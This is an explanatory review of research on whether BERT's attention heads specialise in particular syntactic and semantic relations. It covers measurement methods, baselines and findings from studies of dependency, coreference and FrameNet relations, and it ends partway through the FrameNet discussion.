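# Whether BERT's attention heads specialise in types of semantic relation

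## Attention heads, semantic relations and what specialisation would mean

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and other programs can use those numbers to classify sentences or answer questions. BERT has 144 units called attention heads, which control how information passes between words. Each head gives a weight to every ordered pair of words in a sentence. Since 2019, researchers have compared these weights with catalogues of relations between words to find out whether individual heads correspond to single kinds of relation, such as the relation between an action and its agent or between a country and its capital.

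The expectation that attention heads specialise is older than BERT. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design BERT uses, remarked in passing that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", many of which appear related to syntactic and semantic structure. It supported the remark with example sentences from a translation model rather than measurements. BERT became the model researchers usually tested this on. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of how BERT works, and most of the linguistic ones are about syntax, with fewer about meaning.

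### The model

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all. Most work on semantic relations uses BERT-base or a model of the same shape.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for the passage it belongs to and one for its position, which makes word order available to the heads from the first layer. The input also includes two artificial tokens, CLS and SEP. CLS comes at the start of every input, and its final vector serves as a summary when the task is to classify the whole text. SEP marks the end of each passage.

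BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without labels for grammar or meaning. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, usually replaces them with a blank, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In a second task, the model judges whether one passage followed another in the source text, which is true half the time. If a head links verbs to their agents, it learned to do so because this helped the model predict tokens or judge whether passages were consecutive.

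### What a head computes

A head receives one vector per token and multiplies it by three learned matrices. This gives each token three shorter vectors, its query, its key and its value, of 64 numbers each in BERT-base. To decide how much token *i* draws on token *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length *d*. Without the division, long vectors would give very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected of slowing down learning. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

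αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

The share αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

This example uses the sentence "Dogs chase small cats", without CLS and SEP, and vectors of four numbers instead of 64, so √d = 2. With an invented query of (2, 0, 1, 1) for "chase" and invented keys, the row for "chase" is as follows.

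| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| chase | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| small | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| cats | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |

The exponentials add up to about 31.19, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. In this head, 64% of the attention weight from "chase" goes to "cats". Three more rows, one for each remaining word, complete the attention map. The row for "cats" uses the query of "cats", so the weight from "cats" to "chase" is calculated separately and may be close to zero. Any search for a relation between two words therefore has to check both directions in every head.

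The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads, mixes them with another matrix, adds the result to its input vectors, and passes everything through a small network that processes each position separately. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "cats" already carries information about its neighbours, so an attention weight there links positions in the sentence more than it links the words as a dictionary defines them. The map also doesn't show the value vectors, and a large weight on a tiny value vector changes the head's output very little.

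The weights in each row must sum to 1, so a head has to assign attention even when nothing is relevant to it. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. They guess that attention to SEP works as a null operation when the head's pattern does not apply. Many experiments drop CLS and SEP before looking for the most-attended word.

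### The relations

To test a head, researchers need sentences with the related words already marked. The available inventories differ a good deal in their criteria for relatedness.

*Syntactic dependencies* connect each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "Dogs chase small cats", "cats" is the direct object of "chase". *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) uses the Universal Dependencies scheme, which labels this relation "obj", while Clark and colleagues use the Stanford scheme, which labels it "dobj".

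*Frame elements* come from FrameNet, a database that groups words by the type of situation they evoke. The verb "sell" evokes a commercial transaction, whose elements include a buyer, a seller and goods. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) chose the relations between words and their frame elements for *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* because these relations involve both syntax and semantics.

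*Event roles* are similar, but annotators mark them across longer passages, so an event and its participant may be in different sentences. *BERTering RAMS* (Gangal and Hovy, 2020) takes its event roles from RAMS, a dataset of events and their participants. In one passage, the word "capitulation" signals the event and "Syria" fills the role of place.

*PropBank roles* are numbered, with ARG0 usually the agent of a verb and ARG1 the thing acted on. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) uses these roles, along with general relations such as time and location, to represent the meaning of a sentence as a graph, so that different wordings of the same meaning can share a graph. *Exploring Semantics in Pretrained Language Model Attention* (Charpentier, Cugliari and Guille, 2024) gives the example of "The bears invaded Sicily" and "the bears' invasion of Sicily", which have the same graph, with the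 bears as ARG0 and Sicily as ARG1.

*Attention Understands Semantic Relations* (Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, 2022) tested 95 *Wikidata properties*, which are relations between entities in a public knowledge base. For example, property P36, "capital", connects Russia with Moscow. The test sentences each contained a word that expresses the relation, such as "capital".

*Lexical relations* are relations between the dictionary meanings of words, such as synonymy ("frigid" and "cold") and antonymy ("hot" and "cold"). *Synonyms, Antonyms and Factual Knowledge in BERT Heads* (Serina, Putelli and colleagues, 2023) takes such pairs from the lexical database WordNet.

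The relations in these inventories differ in how much they depend on sentence structure. Swapping the nouns in "Dogs chase small cats" changes the agent, so a head can find agents reliably only if its weights depend on sentence structure. "Frigid" and "cold", however, are synonyms wherever they appear. A head could link them without any sensitivity to sentence structure if its weights simply rose with the similarity of two word vectors, and the same may be true of Moscow and Russia. A head's success with synonyms or capitals is therefore little evidence that it can find agents.

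### Where syntax and meaning overlap

Roles such as agent and patient (the participant acted on) raise a separate difficulty, because they can usually be identified from the grammar. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, illustrate this with an active and a passive sentence. In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is both the grammatical subject and the agent. In "the tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger is still the subject but is now the patient, and the panther is the agent.

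If a collection consists mostly of active sentences, a head that links verbs to their subjects will look like a head that links actions to their agents, and adding more sentences of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Denning and colleagues suspect that natural text contains few hard cases of this kind, because shortcuts such as plausibility are often enough to assign the roles. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", for example, only the boy could plausibly be the agent. They therefore wrote sentences in which either participant could equally well be the agent, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and varied the grammar and the roles independently.

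AMR labels help somewhat to separate semantic relations from syntactic ones, because they stay the same when a verb becomes a noun. But if most ARG0 words in a dataset are subjects of active verbs, a head may still score high on ARG0 by picking out subjects.

### Tracking, selectivity and use

The claim that a head "captures" or "specialises in" the agent relation could mean any of several things, and each requires different evidence.

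A head *tracks* a relation if its weights point to the related word more often than a suitable baseline does. A head is *selective* for a relation if it tracks that relation and not others. The model *uses* a head for a relation if changing the head changes behaviour that depends on the relation. On any natural reading, a head that specialises in a relation is selective for it, but researchers most often measure tracking.

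The invented figures below show how much these can differ. Each is the percentage of cases in which a head attends most to the right word.

| | Agent | Capital of | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| Head B | 39 | 71 | 10 |
| Head C | 38 | 19 | 9 |
| Baseline | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Head A tracks all three relations, so it is not selective for any of them. Head B tracks only "capital of", so it is selective among these three relations, but testing a fourth, such as official languages, might show that it tracks that too. Head C tracks none of the relations in the table.

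Suppose a paper prints only the highest score in each column, as is common. Readers would learn that A is the best head for synonyms, at 55% against a baseline of 10%, and might well conclude that BERT has a synonym head. That conclusion would be false even though every number was correct. To notice the mistake, readers would need the rest of A's row, which papers often leave out. Something similar does happen in BERT, where Gangal and Hovy found that the same head is best for defendants, givers and communicators, among other roles.

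Grammatical roles give further reason to expect this. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested every head separately for each of nine roles, such as attending to subjects, to objects, to neighbouring words or to SEP, so one head could hold several roles. In a BERT-base model trained further on a question-answering task, one head passed the tests for eight of the nine. Some of the field's terms can be confusing here. Htut and colleagues contrast "specialist" heads with "generalist" ones, but they use "generalist" to mean a head from which one could read off the complete grammatical tree of a sentence. A head that is not a generalist in that sense may still track half a dozen relations. Chizhikova and colleagues apply the term "selective" to their classifiers, not to heads, and use it to mean that a classifier does well on the trained model and badly on a control.

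Rogers and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that finding a pattern inside a model does not show how the model uses it. Attention to SEP, for example, takes up most of the weight in the middle layers, but Clark and colleagues estimated that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in those weights would have very little effect on BERT's predictions of hidden words. A head can also matter without being selective. Disabling Head A, by making its weights uniform or removing its output, might ruin the model's handling of synonyms, but probably also its handling of agents and capitals. Disabling Head B might change nothing if other heads supply the same information.

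### Two ways of measuring, and their baselines

The simpler measurement, the *single-head test*, starts from one word of a related pair and counts a head as correct if it gives the other word the largest weight. In the worked example above, the head would pass for the direct object of "chase" and fail for its subject. The test requires no training, and the only choice is which head to report. BERT splits about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data into fragments, so they first convert the map from tokens to words. They add up the weights going to a word's fragments and average the weights coming from them, which keeps each row's sum at 1.

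With 144 heads and two directions, there are 288 candidates for each relation. The best of them will score well partly by luck, especially when there are few examples. Gangal and Hovy deal with this by choosing the head on one set of documents and reporting its accuracy on another.

Some studies measure how much attention weight a head gives to the relevant words, rather than which word gets the most. Kovaleva and colleagues average the weight that a head puts on annotated pairs. Pande and colleagues divide the average weight on the target words by the average weight on all words. They use a statistical test over 1,000 inputs to check that this ratio exceeds 3, because they found that a few extreme sentences can inflate a plain average. They also object, with some justification, that the field has no standard score. An average weight of 0.2 cannot be compared with a top-word accuracy of 20%.

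The *all-head probe* tests what information all the heads carry together. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers while leaving the model unchanged. Clark and colleagues' simplest version learns two multipliers per head, one for each direction of attention, and adds up the multiplied attention weights to decide which word in the sentence another word depends on. Chizhikova and colleagues' classifier instead names the relation among three given words, such as "Russia", "Moscow" and "capital". Each of the 144 heads gives a weight to each of the six ordered pairs of words, so the classifier's input is 864 numbers. Finding a related word is a different task from naming a relation, so accuracies on the two are not comparable. A high score on either task does not imply that any single head tracks the relation, because the probe can combine weak signals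 from many heads.

Both measurements mean little without a baseline. The most basic baseline is chance, which depends heavily on the set-up. For the role of place in Gangal and Hovy's data, picking a random word from the whole document is right 1.7% of the time, and picking one from the same sentence is right 6.8% of the time. Their best head, at 17.8%, is about ten times as accurate as the first baseline but less than three times as accurate as the second. For probes that classify relations, chance also depends on how common each label is. A third of the word pairs in Charpentier and colleagues' data are ARG1, so a classifier that always answered ARG1 would be right a third of the time.

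A harder baseline always picks the word a fixed number of places away, using whichever distance works best for the relation. English adjectives mostly stand just before their noun, and in Htut and colleagues' tests this rule alone finds 78.7% of adjectival modifiers. The best head of BERT-large finds 84.0%, only about five points more. Pande and colleagues found that, on average over four tasks, 71% of the heads that attend to grammatically related words also qualify as heads that attend to nearby words. Probes need this baseline as much as single heads do, because several BERT heads put more than half their attention weight on the previous or the next token, and a classifier that reads every head can learn from them whether two words are neighbours.

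Finally, an untrained model shows how much of a score comes from the architecture, the data or the probe. For the adjectives just mentioned, the best head of a BERT-large with random weights reaches only 11.1%. This control also accounts for the chance that the best of many heads scores well by luck, because the untrained model has as many heads as the trained one. The distance baseline is still needed, because in Htut and colleagues' results the trained head's advantage is 73 points over the untrained model but only five over that baseline. "Untrained" can also mean different things. Clark and colleagues kept BERT's trained vectors for words and positions and randomised the rest, which is a stricter control because a probe can still use the information in those vectors.

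### Numbering of heads

These papers label heads differently, so the labels alone do not show whether two papers have found the same head. Gangal and Hovy count layers and heads from 0, and use a negative head number when they read the weights in the reverse direction, so −1 means head 0 reversed. Serina and colleagues list a layer 12 and a head 12, so they must count from 1. Charpentier and colleagues put the head before the layer, as in H3L4. Clark and colleagues put the layer first but do not state whether they count from 0 or 1.

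The same label may refer to different heads in different papers. In Clark and colleagues' paper, 8-10 is the head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, and in Gangal and Hovy's it is the head that performs best for many event roles. If Clark and colleagues count from 1, their 8-10 is layer 7, head 9 in Gangal and Hovy's numbering, which starts from 0. Even under the same numbering, heads with the same number in different models may not do the same thing. Serina and colleagues used one measure to rank the heads of two versions of BERT-base, one that distinguishes capital letters and one that does not, and the two top fives had no head number in common.

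## Syntactic relations: the heads that do match single relations

The best evidence that single heads match single relations comes from grammar. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found one head in BERT-base that links direct objects to their verbs, another that links determiners such as "the" to their nouns, and several more that are similarly specific. That same year, Kovaleva and colleagues found much less evidence for meaning relations, with two heads out of 144 for FrameNet relations. Researchers still cite the grammatical result as settled. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) says that heads specialising in specific syntactic relations have been "amply shown" to exist.

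### The single-head test on parsed text

Clark and colleagues used *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. Every word has exactly one parent, the word it depends on, except the main word of each sentence, which has none. Linguists usually call the parent the "head", but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads. For each relation, Clark and colleagues applied the single-head test to every attention head in both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent, and reported the best head.

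The fixed-offset baseline measures how often distance alone is enough to find a word's parent. In "Dogs chase small cats", the verb "chase" is two places to the left of its object "cats", so a rule that always picks the word at offset −2 finds the verb. In "Dogs chase cats" the same rule picks "Dogs", and in "Dogs chase the small cats" it picks "the". In the newspaper text the rule is right for 40.0% of direct objects, and no other offset does better. A head has to find verbs at varying distances to improve much on that, and head 8-10 finds the verb for 86.8% of direct objects.

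The table gives ten of the fourteen relations in the paper, with invented examples. The number in brackets is the best offset, counted from the dependent to its parent.

| Relation | Example (dependent → parent) | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | up → give | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 (−1) |
| Determiner | the → cats | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (+1) |
| Direct object | cats → chase | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (−2) |
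| Passive auxiliary | was → punched | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 (+1) |
| Auxiliary | will → chase | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 (+1) |
| Possessive | their → cats | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 (+1) |
| Object of a preposition | garden → in | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 (−2) |
| Adjectival modifier | small → cats | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 (+1) |
| Noun modifying a noun | house → cats | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (+1) |
| Subject | dogs → chase | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (+1) |

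The accuracy column is misleading on its own. Particles have the highest score, but picking the word just before the particle nearly always finds the verb. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head scores 0.2 points higher than picking the next word. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which reported specialised heads in a translation model, calls a head "syntactic" only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than that of the best fixed position. If that means ten percentage points, the best heads for eight of Clark and colleagues' fourteen relations qualify. However, Clark and colleagues included five of the fourteen because heads do well on them. Of the other nine, which are common relations, only determiners, subjects, direct objects and objects of prepositions pass.

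The score for head 7-6 also depends on a generous reading of the annotation. In "the dog's tail", the annotation makes "dog" the dependent of "tail", but in this head "'s" attends to "tail". Clark and colleagues reasonably counted this as correct because BERT was trained on raw text, which doesn't include the annotators' conventions.

Only nine different heads rank first across the fourteen relations. Head 4-10 is best for four relations and head 7-6 for two. Heads 8-10 and 8-11 are each best for one, which is some evidence that they are selective, but the paper does not report their scores on the other relations. It does state that no single head performs well at many relations.

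The overall scores give some indirect support for that. The *unlabeled attachment score* (UAS) is the percentage of words for which a method finds the right parent, regardless of the type of relation. In "Dogs chase small cats", three words have a parent. A rule that always picks the next word is right for "Dogs" and "small" and wrong for "cats", so it scores 67%. On the newspaper text, this rule (the right-branching baseline) scores 26.3, and the best single head scores 34.5. A head that tracked most relations from dependent to parent would score far higher. A head that finds only direct objects has to score low, because most words are not direct objects. We would therefore expect low scores if heads are fairly narrow, but also if most heads tracked nothing.

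### A head for coreference

One result in the same paper is closer to meaning. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, as "Maria" and "she" might. On a standard coreference dataset, head 5-4 gives the most weight to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention is right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word is right 52% of the time. A small system of hand-written rules, which tries matching strings first and then number, gender and person, reaches 69%. Clark and colleagues cut the documents off at 128 tokens to save memory, so the test leaves out the links between distant mentions that make coreference hard.

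Compared with word matching, the head does especially well on mentions that are ordinary noun phrases (58% against 40%). Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. If so, part of its success comes from similarity between words. That explanation works less well for pronouns, since "she" and "Maria" are not synonyms. On pronouns the head scores 64%, against 47% for word matching and 70% for the rules.

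### Whole trees

The parent links of a sentence form a tree, and the attention map of a head that tracked every syntactic relation would contain that tree. Htut and colleagues looked for such a head in BERT-large and in RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained longer on more text.

They first repeated the single-head test, this time ignoring the direction of each link. BERT-large's best heads found 86.4% of objects and 96.3% of determiners, compared with 40.5% and 56.7% for the best fixed position and about 13% for an untrained model. These results are close to Clark and colleagues', although the model was larger and the text was different. RoBERTa's best heads found only 69.3% and 74.4%, even though RoBERTa is better than BERT at a wide range of language tasks, so a better model need not have more specialised heads.

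To build whole trees, they treated each attention map as a network of weighted links and computed its maximum spanning tree, which is the loop-free set of links that connects all the words with the largest total weight. The resulting trees were only slightly better than the right-branching baseline, even though they gave the method, but not the baseline, the correct main word of each sentence as a starting point. In a 2020 survey of this work, Rogers and colleagues concluded that attention weights do not seem to encode syntactic structure directly.

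Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) qualify that conclusion in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, which examined multilingual BERT, a version trained on 104 languages. They multiplied the attention weights in the two directions, so that a link scores high only if both words attend to each other. In English the best head recovered 47% of the links, against 36% for a baseline that joins neighbouring words. The best head beat this baseline in all 18 languages tested, though by only a point in French, Italian and Chinese. When they trained the model further on parsing, the English figure rose to 71%. A single head can evidently represent most of a tree if the model is trained for it, but BERT's ordinary training does not produce such a head.

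### Reading all the heads together

If different heads track different relations, combining all the heads should recover much more of the tree than any single head does. Clark and colleagues tested this with two probes. The simpler one learns two fixed multipliers per head and reached 61 UAS. The other sets each head's multipliers according to the two words, using their GloVe vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. For "the" and "cat", it should learn to rely mostly on head 8-11, the determiner head. This probe reached 77 UAS, more than twice the best single head's 34.5.

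Some of that comes from the words and their order. A small network that receives the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, reaches 58. The attention-only probe scores only three points higher, though it has no information about what the words are. The 19 points between 58 and 77 are a better estimate of what BERT's attention adds. The same probe gets 30 on a BERT with random weights (but trained word and position vectors), so those points do not come from the architecture alone.

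Htut and colleagues concluded that analysing attention weights directly may not reveal much of BERT's syntactic knowledge. The probe suggests that direct analysis misses this knowledge mainly because it reads one head at a time. But as with any probe that uses all heads, the score does not show that specialised heads are responsible.

A method with almost no training supports the same conclusion. In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) chose up to four heads for each relation and direction, averaged their maps, and built trees from the result. With 48 heads, the trees scored 52.0 UAS, compared with 37.2 for the best single head under an earlier method and 35.5 for the right-branching baseline. Most of the improvement came from using several heads, and very little from treating the relations separately. When they used the same eight heads for every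 relation, the trees still scored 51.2, which counts slightly against the idea that each relation has its own head.

### Relations that do not match the annotators' categories

Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested how well the heads fit relations defined by linguists. They chose heads using 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and scored them on news and Wikipedia text, so lucky picks among many heads cannot have inflated the scores much. Single heads of BERT-base still found 84.9% of objects and 95.2% of determiners. But heads and relations often did not match one to one.

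Sometimes several heads share a relation. One head links an adjective to its noun when the noun is at most two positions away, and another does so at longer distances, as for "stable" in "a stable, green economy". Objects are similarly split between a head for nearby verbs and a head for distant ones. The best single head finds a verb's subject 62.7% of the time, and averaging four heads raises this to 76.0%. Averaging helps less for objects (84.9% to 89.3%), so a single head comes closer to capturing that relation.

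A single head can also serve several relations. In multilingual BERT, the same heads served adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners in every language studied except Japanese, and English BERT had heads of this kind too. These heads tend to point to the main word of a phrase, from "small" to "cats" or from "will" to "chase", whatever its part of speech. This would explain why head 4-10 appears in Clark and colleagues' table for four relations, all of which link a subordinate word to the main word of its phrase. If so, the head tracks a category broader than any of the four labels. Objects and noun modifiers also shared at least one head in every language. The heads for subjects were the most selective and rarely served any other relation, except in Japanese.

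A third kind of mismatch comes from the annotation. In "the cat is an animal", the Universal Dependencies scheme makes "animal" the main word and "is" its dependent. BERT's heads fit better if "is" is the main word, as in many school grammars. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed this convention and two others, for "there is" sentences and for lists. Accuracy for subjects rose from 70.1% to 76.0%, but the positional baseline rose much more, from 24.6% to 45.8%. The revised relation is easier to find by counting words, so the heads' advantage over that simple method shrank.

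### Frequent word pairs

All these tests used ordinary text, in which grammatically related words often also tend to occur together, as "drink" and "water" do. A head that gave high weights to such familiar pairs would find the object in "She drank the water", just as an object head would. But in "She poured the water and drank the medicine", it would link "drank" to "water", while an object head would link "drank" to "medicine". A fixed-offset baseline can't distinguish these two kinds of head, because it controls only for the distance between words.

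Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, examined this problem in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. For each of five relations (subject, object, nominal modifier, adverbial modifier and coreference), they ranked all 144 heads by how well they recovered the relation. They used two families of ranking method:

- *Attention-as-classifier* is a version of the single-head test. It starts from the parent and predicts that its dependent is the word that attends to it most.
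- *Leave-one-out* hides the parent behind a mask and predicts that the dependent is the word whose attention weights change most.

Each family also has a norm-based variant, which accounts for the size of the vectors a head passes on. A head scores a hit if the right word is among its top three. This rule is lenient because the largest weight often goes to SEP or punctuation.

If both families identify the heads that track a relation, their rankings should be similar. Ma and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Between the two families, they report correlations below 0.38 for BERT and below 0.49 for RoBERTa, and the paper's heat maps show none above 0.25 for BERT. Within a family, the rankings from a method and its norm-based variant were similar, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.99. The choice of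 family therefore largely determines which heads a researcher identifies as "subject heads".

Low agreement alone does not show that word pairs are the cause, because the two families measure different things and the many heads that track nothing may be ranked almost at random. To test the role of word pairs, Ma and colleagues built two control tasks in which a head that tracks the relation should do badly.

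*Random-word-substitution* puts one word of the pair into a wrong form. In a sentence beginning "Influential members of the House Ways and Means Committee introduced legislation", it changes "introduced" to "introduction", which makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the words nearly the same. *Random-label-matching* leaves the sentence alone but labels a verb and an unrelated word elsewhere in the sentence as verb and subject. Heads that scored high on these controls then moved down the ranking.

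With the controls, the rankings agreed better. For BERT, Ma and colleagues report improvements between 0.10 and 0.79, and for RoBERTa between 0.14 and 0.53. Their wording is ambiguous, but these appear to be gains in the correlation, not its final values. Using both controls together produced the largest gains. The rankings also became more stable across types of text. When Ma and colleagues divided the sentences by length, number of clauses and distance between the related words, rankings from different subsets correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 without controls and 0.75 to 0.96 with them.

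Two methods can agree on the wrong heads, so a more direct check is to measure how well the selected heads perform. The table shows BERT's results for attention-as-classifier, averaged over the five relations and the five top-ranked heads for each. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the last two.

| Test pairs | Heads ranked without controls (%) | Heads ranked with both controls (%) |
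|---|---|---|
| Related words in ordinary text | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Related words that rarely occur together | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Related words, one in a wrong form | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| Unrelated words with a false label | 18.2 | 10.2 |

For the sentences in the second row, Ma and colleagues replaced the dependent with a word of the same part of speech that occurs with its parent fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. The grammar is unchanged, yet the heads score almost 13 points lower, so a good part of their success on ordinary text must depend on familiar combinations of words. Using the controls to choose the heads recovers about four of those points.

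The third row is probably weaker evidence against the heads than it looks. The heads do better on the damaged sentences than on the intact ones, which is odd for a detector of grammatical relations. But a human reader would also take "members" to be the subject of a garbled "introduced", so linking the two words is not clearly a mistake. The false labels in the last row are a better test, and the scores there are low. In a sentence of 25 words, three random guesses would include any given other word about 12% of the time, so 18.2% is only modestly above chance, and the difference disappears with the controls.

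BERT's top heads under leave-one-out ranking, by contrast, do slightly better on the rare pairs than on ordinary text (54.4% against 51.7%). The dependence on familiar pairs therefore appears in the kind of test that Clark and colleagues used, but not in every way of ranking heads.

Together, these results show that some top-ranked heads respond to words that often occur together, whether or not the words are syntactically related. Ma and colleagues report averages over relations and heads, and do not test 8-10 or any other well-known head separately, so the results do not show which heads do this. Heads that seem to match semantic relations may also be responding to words that often occur together, as "Russia" and "Moscow" do.

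### What survives of the 2019 finding

The evidence is strongest for the determiner and direct-object heads. Three groups found them, in two sizes of BERT and on different collections of text, with accuracies around 40 points or more above those from always choosing the word at the best fixed position. Word co-occurrence can hardly explain the determiner head, since "the" occurs with nearly every noun, so co-occurrence alone would not pick out the right one. It could explain some of the direct-object result, and testing that head on rare verb–object pairs would help show how much. For many other relations, the advantage over a positional rule is small, or the best head matches several relations at once.

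A few heads track particular syntactic relations very well, and some may be selective for them, but this doesn't show that BERT uses them. The most interesting evidence on whether it does is in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023). They retrained BERT-base from several random starting points and measured at intervals how well the best head for each relation found a word's syntactic parent. The score jumped abruptly early in training. Shortly afterwards, the model began to do much better on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence above a slightly different ungrammatical one.

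Chen and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for normally trained models and 50% for guessing. Rewarding such attention did not raise the BLiMP score, and it made the model worse at predicting hidden words. Among normally trained models with different random starting points, those with better syntactic heads did not have better abilities. The penalty experiment supports the view that BERT needs attention between related words to learn grammar well. It does not show whether BERT needs one head per relation, because the penalty affected attention between related words in general.

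Few studies intervene on the model in this way. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and classed 81% of them as purely observational. It also found that 69% dealt only with English, and some evidence suggests that this focus overstates how well heads match syntactic relations across languages. In multilingual BERT, Limisiewicz and colleagues' groups of up to four heads averaged 73.2% on English relations, 20 points above the positional baseline. For Korean they averaged 32.4%, nine points below the baseline.

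## FrameNet: two heads out of 144

In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues searched BERT-base for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, for example linking "sell" to the buyer and the goods, and found two that stood out. Later papers have cited this result both as evidence that some heads encode such relations and as evidence that heads do not specialise in them. It supports neither reading well, because Kovaleva and colleagues did not compare one type of relation with another.

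### Five kinds of attention map

Kovaleva and colleagues first looked through BERT's attention maps by eye and distinguished five patterns:

- *Vertical*: nearly all tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, usually CLS or SEP, which shows up as a stripe.
- *Diagonal*: each token attends to the one before or after it.
- *Vertical and diagonal*: a mixture of stripes and attention to neighbours.
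- *Block*: when the input is a pair of sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence.
- *Heterogeneous*: the map varies with the input and has no fixed shape.

They expected grammar and meaning to appear mainly in heterogeneous maps. To estimate how common these are, they labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a convolutional network to sort the rest. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The maps came from copies of BERT, each trained further on one of seven tasks. Heterogeneous maps made up 32% of the total for MRPC, a task about paraphrases in the news, and 61% for QQP, a similar task about questions. In a model with 144 heads, that is between 46 and 88 heads.

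Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds on the heads that could carry linguistic information, since a map can vary with the input for other reasons. But the bound is not strict. Clark and colleagues' direct-object head, for example, attends so much to SEP that the network could easily class its map as vertical. Rogers and colleagues, whose survey has three authors in common with the original paper, put the share of heterogeneous heads below 50%, which is inconsistent with the figure for QQP.

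### From FrameNet to 473 sentences

For the frame experiment, Kovaleva and colleagues used BERT without further training. They took their material from FrameNet's example sentences. In each sentence, annotators have marked one word that evokes a frame (the predicate) and the phrases that fill the frame's roles. In *FrameNet*, Baker (2014) counted almost 1,200 frames, 13,000 word senses and 200,000 annotations in the database.

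The experiment covers only core frame elements. *Border Conflicts*, an account of FrameNet's annotation practice, defines these as the elements "conceptually necessary" to a frame. A sale needs a buyer, for example, while its time and place are peripheral. Annotators also ignore any participant that has no grammatical connection to the predicate, even if the surrounding text mentions it. Every pair of words in the experiment is therefore linked grammatically as well as semantically.

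Kovaleva and colleagues used three filters to narrow the sentences down to 473. They kept only frame elements of at most three tokens, because some annotated phrases are long. They dropped sentences of more than 12 tokens, because annotators mark one frame per sentence and a long sentence is likely to contain other, unmarked frames. They also required the linked words to be at least two tokens apart, so that a head could not do well just by attending to neighbouring tokens.

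### The score

Kovaleva and colleagues did not check whether the related word got the largest weight, as the single-head test does. For each sentence, they took the largest weight that a head gave to any pair of tokens belonging to the annotated link. They then averaged these maxima:

score(h) = (1/473) Σₛ max₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ αᵢⱼ(h, s)

Here *h* is the head, *s* runs over the sentences, and (*i*, *j*) runs over the token pairs in the link. If a frame element has two tokens and the head gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.15 from the predicate, the sentence contributes 0.15. The paper does not specify whether weights from the frame element to the predicate also count.

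The two best heads scored 0.201 and 0.209. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because they don't show how often a head gives the right word the most weight. A head could average 0.20 by giving the pair a weight of 0.20 in every sentence, and some other word might always get more. It could also average 0.20 if the weight were 1 for 95 sentences and 0 for the other 378, in which case the right word would get the most weight a fifth of the time.

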